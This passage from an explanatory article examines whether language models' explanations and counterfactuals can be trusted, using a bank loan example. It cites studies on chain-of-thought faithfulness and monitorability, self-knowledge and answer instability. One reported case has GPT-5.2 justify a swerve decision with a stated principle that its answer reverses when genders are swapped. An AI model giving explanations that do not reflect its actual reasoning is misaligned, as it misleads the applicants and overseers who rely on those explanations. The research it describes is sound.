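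Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, showed observers the written reasoning of three smaller models on the same seven datasets and looked separately at the pairs in which the decision changed. On those pairs, the reasoning lowered the observers' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, although a perfect predictor would have gained 6 to 10. The overall benefit must therefore have come from pairs in which the decision stayed the same, whereas a refused applicant needs to know about those in which it changed.

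Explanations can also mislead observers. In 5% to 15% of cases in the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the model's explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

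Researchers disagree about whether a model has any special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations. When they replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision, the gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so other models' explanations still provided most of the benefit. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with other models'. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two models on records of one model's behaviour, as the other model predicted that behaviour equally well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier that sees only the input can match models' reports about themselves.

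### When the same file gets different answers

Unlike the example bank's formula, which always gives the same file the same score, a language model may answer differently when someone rewords the question or when it samples its words at random, as chatbots usually do. In the 2025 study, Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings with random sampling. Its decisions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. This instability doesn't explain most of the failed counterfactuals, because 91.4% of them failed under all 50 wordings. But the smallest valid change ends in or near that band, so even a counterfactual that makes exactly that change could fail the next time someone asks.

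Further training can greatly increase this instability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B to reason more briefly. On the diabetes task, the share of repeated answers that matched the model's most common answer fell from 99.4% to 83.5% in one version. The gain from reading its reasoning fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, although the reasoning still named blood glucose as the main factor.

For a model like this, a counterfactual's validity is a probability, which one successful query can't establish. Suppose the bank's language model approves the applicant's file 60% of the time once she has repaid 6. A single check will probably pass, but she would have a 40% chance of refusal when she reapplies. If repaying 8 raised the approval rate to 98%, she would need the extra 2 as a safety margin, like the one that protects against retraining, even if the model never changed. The bank could reduce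 the problem by keeping the prompt wording constant and turning off random sampling, or by taking the majority of several answers for each application.
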